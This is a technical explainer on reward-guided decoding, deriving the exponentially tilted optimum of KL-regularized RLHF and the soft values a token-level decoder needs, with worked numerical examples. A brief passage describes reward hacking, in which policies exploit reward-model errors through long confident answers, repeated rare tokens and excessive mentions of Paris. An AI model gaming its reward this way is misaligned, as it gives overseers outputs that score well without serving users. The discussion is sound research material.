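# Reward-guided decoding as a way to solve KL-regularized reinforcement learning at inference time

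## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

Reward-guided decoding methods steer the text a language model produces without changing the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it. A separate function scores the text, or predicts its score once complete, and that score shifts the choice of each next word or passage. These methods are an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights so that the model's responses score well on a measure of human preference while staying close to the responses it gave before. Researchers combine these two aims in one objective, the expected reward of a response minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

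### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the response already exists, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The prompt together with the unfinished response is the prefix; write s_t for the prefix just before token t. The probability of a whole response y is then the product of its next-token probabilities:

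π(y|x) = π(y_1|s_1) × π(y_2|s_2) × … × π(y_T|s_T)

The last token, y_T, is a special end-of-sequence token. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes its probability as a separate factor in the probability of the response, because a response is finished only when the model generates this token. A policy is any rule that assigns next-token probabilities in this way, and so assigns a probability to every whole response.

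Suppose a prompt asks for a verdict on a restaurant, and a language model responds with two words. The first is either "Quite" (probability 0.6) or "Very" (0.4). After "Quite", the words "good" and "bad" each have probability 0.5. After "Very", "good" has probability 0.9 and "bad" has 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "Very good", 0.30 each for "Quite good" and "Quite bad", and 0.04 for "Very bad".

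Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. In the example, it starts with "Quite" and ends with a response of probability 0.30, so it misses "Very good", the most probable response. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it, so over many samples each response appears as often as the product above implies.

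Most practical rules lie somewhere between greedy choice and plain sampling. Temperature sampling divides the model's raw token scores z_i by a number τ before converting them to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

At τ = 1 this is ancestral sampling. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, notes that a τ near zero approaches greedy decoding and a very large τ approaches a uniform draw from the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a very small k makes the output nearly deterministic, and a very large k can make it degenerate. A common variant, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold, so the number of tokens kept varies.

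*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that greedy decoding and temperature sampling are exact solutions of the same optimisation problem, which trades the expected model score against a regularisation term. For temperature sampling, this term is τ times the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread. The RLHF objective has a similar form, but it uses a reward instead of the model's own score and favours closeness to an existing model instead of spread.

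Applying the temperature formula to each next token has a different effect from applying it to whole responses, and this difference matters throughout what follows. In the restaurant example, setting τ = 0.5 at each token lowers the probability of "Very good" from 0.36 to about 0.30, because the rule favours "Quite" at the first step regardless of what can follow it. Sharpening the four response probabilities directly, by squaring and rescaling them, would instead raise the probability of "Very good" to about 0.42.

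### Reward models

The score in RLHF usually comes from a reward model, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. People find it hard to give an answer an absolute score but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better, so developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs to compare.

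The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r_A and r_B, it sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), averaged over the data, with y_c the response the labeller chose and y_r the one the labeller rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to this loss; a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point adds 1.31.

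The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the formula's predictions. It also doesn't change how the RLHF objective ranks policies, because every policy's expected reward rises by the same amount. The scale of the rewards matters, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving the weight on the drift penalty.

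A reward model of this kind scores finished responses because of how developers build it. Labellers compare complete answers. The model is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the internal state at the last token, often the end-of-sequence token, into a number. The loss depends only on that number. The network will also return a score for half a sentence, but training has not tied that score to the quality of the answer the half-sentence might become. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the focus on finished responses by setting the reward to zero at every token except the end-of-sequence token.

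Lambert distinguishes two kinds of function that apply to unfinished text. Value functions predict the reward still to come from a given prefix, while outcome reward models estimate at every token the chance that the final answer will be correct. Each needs its own training data and loss. Training a Bradley-Terry reward model does not also produce these functions, which accounts for much of the difficulty of guided decoding.

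### KL divergence

The penalty in RLHF needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref. This is a frozen language model, most often the instruction-tuned model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

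In this example, the restaurant model is the reference. Another policy starts with "Very" with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4 and, after "Quite", chooses "good" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. After "Very", its probabilities are the same as the reference's.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quite good | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.223 | −0.054 |
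| Quite bad | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.609 | −0.097 |
| Very good | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.560 | 0.353 |
| Very bad | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.560 | 0.039 |

The last column sums to about 0.24 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.33, so the order matters. RLHF averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is severe when the policy often produces text that is very unlikely under the reference model. The divergence is infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

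The same figure follows from the next-token distributions. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio for a response splits into one log-ratio per token. Averaging each of these over the next token, with the prefix held fixed, gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)) ]

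In the example, the choice of the first word contributes 0.184 nats. The second contributes 0.193 after "Quite", which the policy writes with probability 0.3, and nothing after "Very". The total is 0.184 + 0.3 × 0.193, again about 0.24. The prefixes in the formula come from the policy, not the reference model, so an early change in wording affects which later divergences count toward the total. Small shifts also add up over a long answer. If a method moves each next-token distribution by only 0.02 nats, the total reaches 6 nats after 300 tokens.

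The decoding rules described earlier are also policies, so their drift from the model they decode can be measured with the same KL divergence that RLHF uses. If top-k sampling keeps tokens with total probability 0.95, the divergence at that step is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. Greedy decoding in the restaurant example always returns one response of probability 0.30, which gives a divergence of 1.2 nats.

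A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but can be negative when the sample is small. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using the chain rule and computing the next-token divergence exactly, over the whole vocabulary, at each position of a sampled response. They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after training it to write positive film reviews. Both estimates averaged 6.76 nats, but the exact next-token terms reduced the standard deviation for a single sample from 0.16 to 0.11. A divergence of 6.76 nats means that the probability the trained model gives its own reviews is, as a geometric mean, about 860 times the probability the original model gave them.

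### The RLHF objective

With these pieces the objective takes one line:

maximise over π: E_{y∼π} [r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In practice developers average it over a set of prompts. The number β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose that in the restaurant example a response has reward 1 if it ends in "good" and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.66 for the reference model and 0.87 for the shifted policy, a gain of 0.21 with a KL divergence of 0.24 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only about 0.02, so the shifted policy scores much higher on the objective. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.24, which exceeds the gain, so the reference model scores higher.

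The penalty exists because the reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. With β = 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repetitions of rare tokens that raise the score. In a 2022 experiment that he reproduces, Anthropic split its preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. Training a policy against one model kept improving that model's score, but after roughly 150,000 training samples the improvement no longer carried over to the other.

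The KL penalty is a crude safeguard against overfitting to the reward. It penalizes helpful and harmful departures from the reference model equally when their log-ratios are the same, and it does not correct the reward. It keeps the policy among responses that the reference model might plausibly have written, where the reward model is more likely to have seen similar text. Mudgal and colleagues, working with Google's small PaLM 2-XXS model, limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because policies beyond that point showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

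According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included the KL penalty in 2026. But many developers drop it when they train reasoning models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The objective with a positive β therefore describes training on human preferences better than it describes this newer kind of training.

Most work that optimises the objective by changing the model's weights uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model minus the KL penalty, and adjusts the weights in small, clipped steps to make better-than-expected tokens more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model.

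Either way, training produces new weights fitted to one reward and one value of β, and a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. Mudgal and colleagues contrast such methods with add-ons that act only during generation. The simplest add-on is best-of-N, which draws N complete responses from the frozen model and returns the one with the highest reward. A more direct reason to look for such an add-on is that the best policy for the objective has a known form, the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Both the reference model and the reward are available before policy training begins, so the question is whether a developer can pursue the same objective with frozen weights, by changing only how text is sampled.

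## The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward

The best policy for the RLHF objective at a given prompt x has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by the partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The resulting policy is called the tilted optimum. We can derive it in a few lines of algebra, which also give exactly how much lower any other policy scores on the KL-regularized objective.

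### Deriving the optimum

Write J(π) for the objective at one prompt. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets add up to Z(x) instead of one. Each of those terms equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting this and taking log Z(x) out of the sum gives

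J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes essentially these steps for language models. Only the last term depends on the policy. It subtracts β KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximiser, with a score of β log Z(x). Every other policy falls short of that score by exactly the amount subtracted. This divergence compares the policy with the optimum, whereas the penalty in the original objective compares it with the reference model.

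The result extends to a whole set of prompts because the average objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. Uniqueness requires a positive β. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives it from the objective's strict concavity when β is positive, which rules out two different maximisers. At β = 0, any mixture of responses tied for the highest reward would be optimal.

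The derivation also assumes that Z(x) is finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound, and that π can be any probability distribution over responses. A particular neural network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

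| Response | Reward | Reference | Reference × exp(r), β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.369 | 0.211 | 0.517 |

At β = 1 the products sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy. The expected reward rises from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.811 under the optimal policy, and the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model is 0.252 nats. The score is 0.811 − 0.252 = 0.559, which equals log Z.

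The shortfall identity holds in this example. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its score is its expected reward, 0.35. That is 0.209 below the optimum, and KL(π_ref ‖ π*) is also 0.209. A policy that always returns C gets a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats, so its score is −1.00. Its shortfall of 1.55 equals −log 0.211, where 0.211 is the probability of C under π*.

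Halving β to 0.5 squares the exponential factors, which become 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Z is then 5.277, the expected reward is 1.385 and the KL divergence is 1.106 nats. The score is 1.385 − 0.5 × 1.106 = 0.832. The policy that was optimal at β = 1 would score 0.685 at β = 0.5.

Both optima lie on the best attainable reward–KL curve. A policy with a higher expected reward than the tilted optimum at the same or a lower KL divergence would also have a higher score, which is impossible because the tilted optimum maximizes the score. Varying β therefore traces the highest expected reward that any method can reach at each KL divergence, whether or not it trains the weights.

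Trained policies can fall visibly below this curve. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since a better policy existed at the same divergence, PPO had not found the optimum of its objective.

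### Large and small β

The ratio between two responses shows how β works:

π*(C|x) / π*(A|x) = [π_ref(C|x) / π_ref(A|x)] × exp((r_C − r_A)/β)

In the example, A is 14 times as likely as C under the reference model, but C's reward is two points higher. The two responses are equally likely under the optimal policy when β = 2/log 14, or about 0.76. A is more likely than C above that value and less likely below it.

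As β grows, all the exponential factors approach one, so the optimum approaches the reference model. At β = 10, the three probabilities are 0.675, 0.266 and 0.059, close to their reference values. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, C has probability 0.9998. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they split the probability in the limit in proportion to their reference probabilities.

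Ties matter most when the reward is binary, for example 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The small-β limit is then the reference model with the invalid answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training may not reach this limit. It predicts qualitatively that if no setting of the network's weights represents the filtered distribution, the optimiser will tend towards reachable policies that are almost always valid but put nearly all their probability on a few answers. This possible failure is one reason for interest in sampling from the optimum directly, since a sampler does not need a single set of weights that represents it.

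Reweighting can make a good response more common only if the reference model can already produce it. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for any reward and any value of β, because the exponential factor multiplies zero. A very small reference probability is almost as limiting. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 20.7 points higher to become as likely as one that the reference model was nearly certain to give.

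### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted optimum is the posterior. To make this literal, they define an event that occurs with probability exp(r) for a response with reward r, so that conditioning the reference model on the event gives the tilted optimum.

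A probability cannot exceed one, so the derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. It also sets β = 1. Neither assumption is very restrictive. If the highest possible reward is r_max, subtracting it from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, and dividing the rewards by β restores the general case. The event then has probability exp((r − r_max)/β).

This reading leads to a sampling procedure. In the example at β = 1, the event has probability 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. A program can draw a response from the reference model, keep it with that probability, and otherwise discard it and draw again. The responses it keeps are exact samples from the tilted optimum, and the model's weights never change. But the program discards most of its draws, keeping 24% at β = 1 and just under 10% at β = 0.5. With a real language model and a small β, it can keep far too few for the method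 to be practical.

Korbak and colleagues classify this procedure, rejection sampling, as a decoding-time counterpart to training. Training with a KL penalty corresponds to variational inference, which searches for the network closest to the posterior. Decoding-time methods correspond to sampling-based inference, which draws samples from the posterior without fitting a new network. Both approaches have the same target, and either can fail because the reward defines the wrong target or because the method approximates the right one badly. Better decoding can reduce the approximation error, but it can't correct the reward.

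People disagree about whether the posterior is the right target. Korbak and colleagues hold that a language model should keep a spread of responses even when the reward is perfect, and that maximising reward alone destroys this spread. The forum version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, includes an example in which a model trained to mention Paris, with no extra reward for repetition, ended up mentioning it as often as possible. One commenter replied that the best output is not random, that a developer who wants diversity should put it in the reward, and that staying close to web text seemed "more of a hack". Another commenter saw closeness to existing data as important protection against bad feedback. The algebra is the same on either view, but the case for sampling from π* instead of searching for the highest reward is much stronger if the reward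 is unreliable.

The result describes the end point of successful optimisation, and real training may stop well before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that such limiting results only suggest what happens in practice, and reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

Korbak and colleagues also name an observation that their account leaves unexplained. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The closed form accounts for part of this. When β is large, the optimum's gain in expected reward is approximately Var/β and its KL divergence approximately Var/(2β²), where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference model. Eliminating β gives

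gain ≈ √(2 × Var × KL)

In the three-response example, the approximation is within about 2% of the true gain at β = 10, but at β = 0.5 it gives 0.85 when the true gain is 1.03. It applies to optimal policies near the reference model, so it does not explain why the pattern held throughout training.

### Recovering the reward from two policies

Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

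r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model gives the reward up to a constant. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratio is −0.559 for A and 1.441 for C. Adding log Z = 0.559 recovers the rewards, 0 and 2.

DPO relies on this inversion. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the unknown constant cancels in that difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the reward model in the preference loss with log-ratios. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss for a policy π_θ is

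−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Minimising this loss fits a reward model whose tilted optimum is π_θ itself, so there is no separate reinforcement learning step.

The inversion also works for models trained without a KL penalty. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for one particular reward, the log-ratio between it and the original model. Knowing that a policy solves some KL-regularized problem is therefore not very informative. Guided decoding needs a policy that solves the problem for the reward the developer chose.

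### From control theory to language models

The exponential form is older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s, where Kappen and Todorov reached it independently. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves at random between states and a controller that may change the transition probabilities at a cost equal to the KL divergence. The best controller multiplies each original transition probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from the next state onward. A transition with zero original probability stays at zero, as does a response with zero probability under the reference model.

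Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a related form to infer rewards from behaviour. They modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh by giving each route a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, then adjusted the reward to fit more than 100,000 miles of driving data. Their formula for a predictable road network contains no reference model. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for routes of equal length, this is equivalent to using a uniform reference model. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results. The reference model used in fine-tuning is far from uniform and supplies most of what makes the output readable.

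### What the equivalence covers

The objective depends on a policy only through the probabilities it gives to responses. If a retrained network gives every response the same probability as a frozen network with a guided decoder does, the two systems have the same expected reward and KL divergence, and therefore the same objective value. This holds even though one stores the change in its weights and the other computes it during generation. They may still need very different amounts of compute to run, and further training may affect them very differently.

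Changing the prompt also creates a new policy. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) personalises a frozen model by adding attributes such as "Direct" or "Concise" to the user's request. It measures the effect with the same log-ratio, comparing the probability of a response with and without the added words, and picks attributes that favour the responses the user preferred.

The equivalence assumes that the policy chooses everything in the response, but an agent that calls a search engine or runs code also receives text it did not choose. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a minimal counterexample in which the policy has one possible action and a fair coin then sets the reward to 0 or 1, so every policy scores 0.5. Reweighting whole sequences, including the coin flip, would raise the chance of a reward of 1 to 0.73 at β = 1 and give a score of 0.62, which no policy can achieve.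 In such settings, the reweighting may change the policy's choices but must not change the probabilities of the tool's outputs.

### Why Z(x) is out of reach

Z(x) is easy to compute for three responses, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible responses of exactly 20 tokens. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) notes that with no limit on length, the sum runs over a countably infinite set of strings.

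Ziebart and colleagues faced a similar explosion in the number of routes, and avoided it by working backwards from the destination. Many routes pass through the same road segment, so they needed only one calculation per segment, and their network had just over 300,000 segments. In text, different prefixes can rarely share a calculation this way, because the model's next-token probabilities and the final reward can depend on every earlier token.

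Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so sampling can estimate it. The estimate is correct on average but unreliable when β is small, because rare responses with high rewards account for most of the average. In the example at β = 0.5, C accounts for 52% of Z, but ten draws from the reference model do not include C 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a sample without C gives an estimate below a thousandth of the true value.

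Z(x) cancels when we compare two finished responses, so their relative probability under the optimal policy is easy to compute. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use this to weight a batch of sampled responses before choosing among them. Sampling a response from the optimal policy one token at a time is harder, because each token's probability depends on a sum like Z(x) over all possible continuations.

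## What a next-token rule must know to reproduce the optimum

A frozen language model can sample exactly from the tilted optimum, one token at a time, if the decoder has one extra number for each candidate token. That number is hard to compute because it summarises every way the reference model might finish the response. Guided-decoding methods usually substitute a number that is easier to compute, and how far their output departs from the optimum depends on the substitute.

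### The exact next-token rule

Write s for a prefix and sa for the same prefix with token a added. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that result when the reference model finishes s:

W(s) = E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) | s ]

Before any tokens are generated, W(x) is the partition function Z(x). For a finished response, there is nothing left to average, so W is exp(r/β).

The tilted optimum gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β)/Z(x). Adding this up over all responses that begin with s gives the probability that the optimum produces that prefix:

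π*(s|x) = π_ref(s|x) W(s) / Z(x)

The probability of the next token is the probability of sa divided by the probability of s. Z(x) cancels:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) W(sa) / W(s)

The soft value, V(s) = β log W(s), expresses the same quantity on the scale of the reward. In terms of V the rule becomes

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

The decoder multiplies each candidate token's reference probability by the exponentiated soft value of the prefix extended by that token, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in terms of W and the identity that links W to the soft value.

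We can check this rule on the restaurant model from the first section, where "good" has a reward of 1 and follows "Quite" with probability 0.5 and "Very" with probability 0.9. At β = 0.5, "good" has weight e², or 7.39, and "bad" has weight 1. W is then 4.19 after "Quite" and 6.75 after "Very", which gives soft values of 0.717 and 0.955. The rule raises the probability of "Very" from 0.4 to 0.518, and the probability of "good" after "Quite" from 0.5 to 0.881. The probability of "Quite good" is therefore 0.482 × 0.881 = 0.425. Reweighting the whole response gives the same result, 0.30 × 7.39 / 5.22 = 0.425.

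Probabilists call this reweighting a Doob transform. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) derives it for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample, such as an image, in many small steps. The rule has the same form there, with the noisy intermediate state in place of the prefix.

Knowing W at every prefix can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the optimum never gives a token more than twice its reference probability. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that rejection sampling on whole responses of H tokens may still need 2^H draws or more, because the factors of two multiply. A sampler with exact values of W can accept or reject each token separately, using about two draws per token. For 20 tokens, that is about 40 draws instead of a million. But computing W exactly is typically also intractable, since W at the prompt is the partition function.

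### The soft Bellman recursion

In control terms, the soft value is the best score any policy can reach from the prefix onward, where the score is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence the policy adds after the prefix. This follows from working backwards from finished responses, where V equals the reward.

Consider a prefix s, and let Q(s,a) be the best score attainable after adding token a. The policy has to choose a next-token distribution that maximises the average of Q(s,a) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution. This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses and Q in place of the reward, so it has the same solution:

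π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Q(s,a) = E[ V(s′) ], averaged over the states s′ that can follow

These are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum of Q over actions with a smoothed maximum weighted by the reference model.

In a general control problem, the recursion alternates between averages inside the exponential, over actions, and averages outside it, over random outcomes. Text generation has no random outcomes of this kind. Adding a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, so Q(s,a) is simply V(sa). Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this fact to remove the recursion. Substituting V(sa) for Q(s,a) and exponentiating gives

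exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β)

The right-hand side is an ordinary average over the reference model's next token. Applying the same equation to V(sa), and then to every longer prefix until the response ends, gives

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) | s ]

This is the soft value defined earlier. Its recursive definition involves the best possible future policy, but the final formula involves only the frozen reference model. A developer can therefore estimate V(s) by sampling many completions of the prefix from that model, without first finding the optimal policy.

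The simplification fails if a tool adds unpredictable text, as in the coin-flip counterexample from *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. The collapsed formula overestimates the value there because it averages over the coin inside the exponential, whereas the recursion correctly averages outside it.

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response recovers the tilted optimum. Each factor is π_ref(y_t|s_t) exp([V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]/β), so every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

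π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( [r(x,y) − V(x)] / β )

Since V(x) = β log Z(x), this is the closed form from the previous section.

The differences V(sa) − V(s) also divide the final reward among the tokens. In the restaurant example at β = 0.5, the soft value at the prompt is 0.826. Adding "Very" raises it by 0.129, and adding "good" raises it by 0.045, to the reward of 1. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that a verdict on the finished response does not by itself determine such a division. Here, β and the reference model's probabilities provide the additional information.

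### Why other scores do not cancel

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the general form of token-level guidance as adding w times a score for the extended prefix to each token's log-probability. In this report's notation, w is 1/β. According to the paper, methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

Let f be any such score, equal to the true reward on finished responses. At each prefix the decoder has to divide by a normalizer, N(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(f(sa)/β). It helps to compare this with the score of the prefix itself by writing c(s) = N(s)/exp(f(s)/β). Multiplying the next-token probabilities then gives

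π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( [r(x,y) − f(x)] / β ) / [ c(s_1) × c(s_2) × … × c(s_T) ]

The numerator is what the tilted optimum requires. The denominator is a product of local corrections, and this product can differ between responses because they pass through different prefixes. The result matches the optimum only if the product is the same for every response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* derives this condition for guidance by expected reward, and notes that it can fail even when the scores cancel along the response.

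For the soft value, every c(s) equals one, as the soft Bellman recursion states. Other scores can give the right next-token probabilities only if, at each step, they differ from the soft value by the same constant for all candidate tokens, since normalization cancels that constant. At almost every step, the end-of-sequence token is a candidate and its score is the true reward, so the constant has to be zero.

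Suppose the decoder in the restaurant example uses expected reward instead. The scores are 0.5 after "Quite" and 0.9 after "Very". At β = 0.5, c is 1.08 at the prompt, 1.54 after "Quite" and 1.12 after "Very". Responses that begin with "Quite" are therefore divided by 1.67, and those that begin with "Very" by 1.21. "Quite good" gets probability 0.355 instead of 0.425. The value of c is larger after "Quite" because the outcome there is less certain, so guidance by expected reward gives too little weight to prefixes whose outcomes are still uncertain.

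Rohatgi and colleagues construct a more extreme failure. Their reference model generates H tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the fraction of ones, and β is 1/H. The optimum generates a 1 with probability 0.73 at every step. They then delay the exact values by one token, so the score of sa depends only on s. Every candidate token therefore has the same score, which normalization cancels, and the decoder reproduces the reference model. Its objective value is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the optimum, even though each delayed value of W is within a factor of two of the correct one.

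A wrong score is less harmful if it satisfies the recursion for a different reward, because the decoder then samples exactly from the tilted optimum for that reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in this case the output error depends on the score error and does not grow with response length.

### Four candidate scores

Papers on guided decoding use similar words for quantities that can differ greatly. Four of them matter here.

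| Score for prefix s | Definition | Assumption about the rest of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied to the prefix | r(x, s) | None: the network treats the text as finished |
| Expected value under the reference | E_ref[r given s] | The reference model writes it without guidance |
| Unregularized optimal value | Highest r among possible completions | The policy can reach the best completion at no cost |
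| Soft value | β log E_ref[exp(r/β) given s] | Guidance continues, at a cost of β per nat of drift |

The reward model's output on a prefix has no fixed relation to the other three, because training constrains only its scores for finished responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) criticises ARGS, an early method, for guiding tokens with a reward model trained on full sequences. The paper proposes training the reward model on partial sequences too, but proves that the resulting policy is a ratio of two different RLHF policies, and that obtaining a token-level policy equivalent to a single RLHF policy is intractable.

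Expected value under the reference forecasts the reward if guidance stops after the next token. Mudgal and colleagues, who use this score in controlled decoding, prove that it is optimal for a token-by-token objective, which they note is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses. But a guided decoder continues to use guidance after the next token, so it can exploit an opportunity that the unguided reference model would usually miss, and the expected value does not account for that.

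The unregularized optimal value errs the other way, because it equals the reward of the best completion, however unlikely that completion is. Suppose a strict format rule gives valid responses reward 0 and invalid ones a reward of minus infinity. The unregularized value is then 0 if any valid completion exists, so guiding with it bans the tokens that make validity impossible and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Programs that force a model's output to fit a grammar commonly work this way. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) contrasts this hard masking with exact conditional sampling, which weights each token by the probability that the unguided model would go on to finish a valid response. If two tokens each have probability 1/2, and valid completions follow the first 1% of the time and the second 99% of the time, hard masking chooses the first token half the time,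 while exact sampling chooses it 1% of the time.

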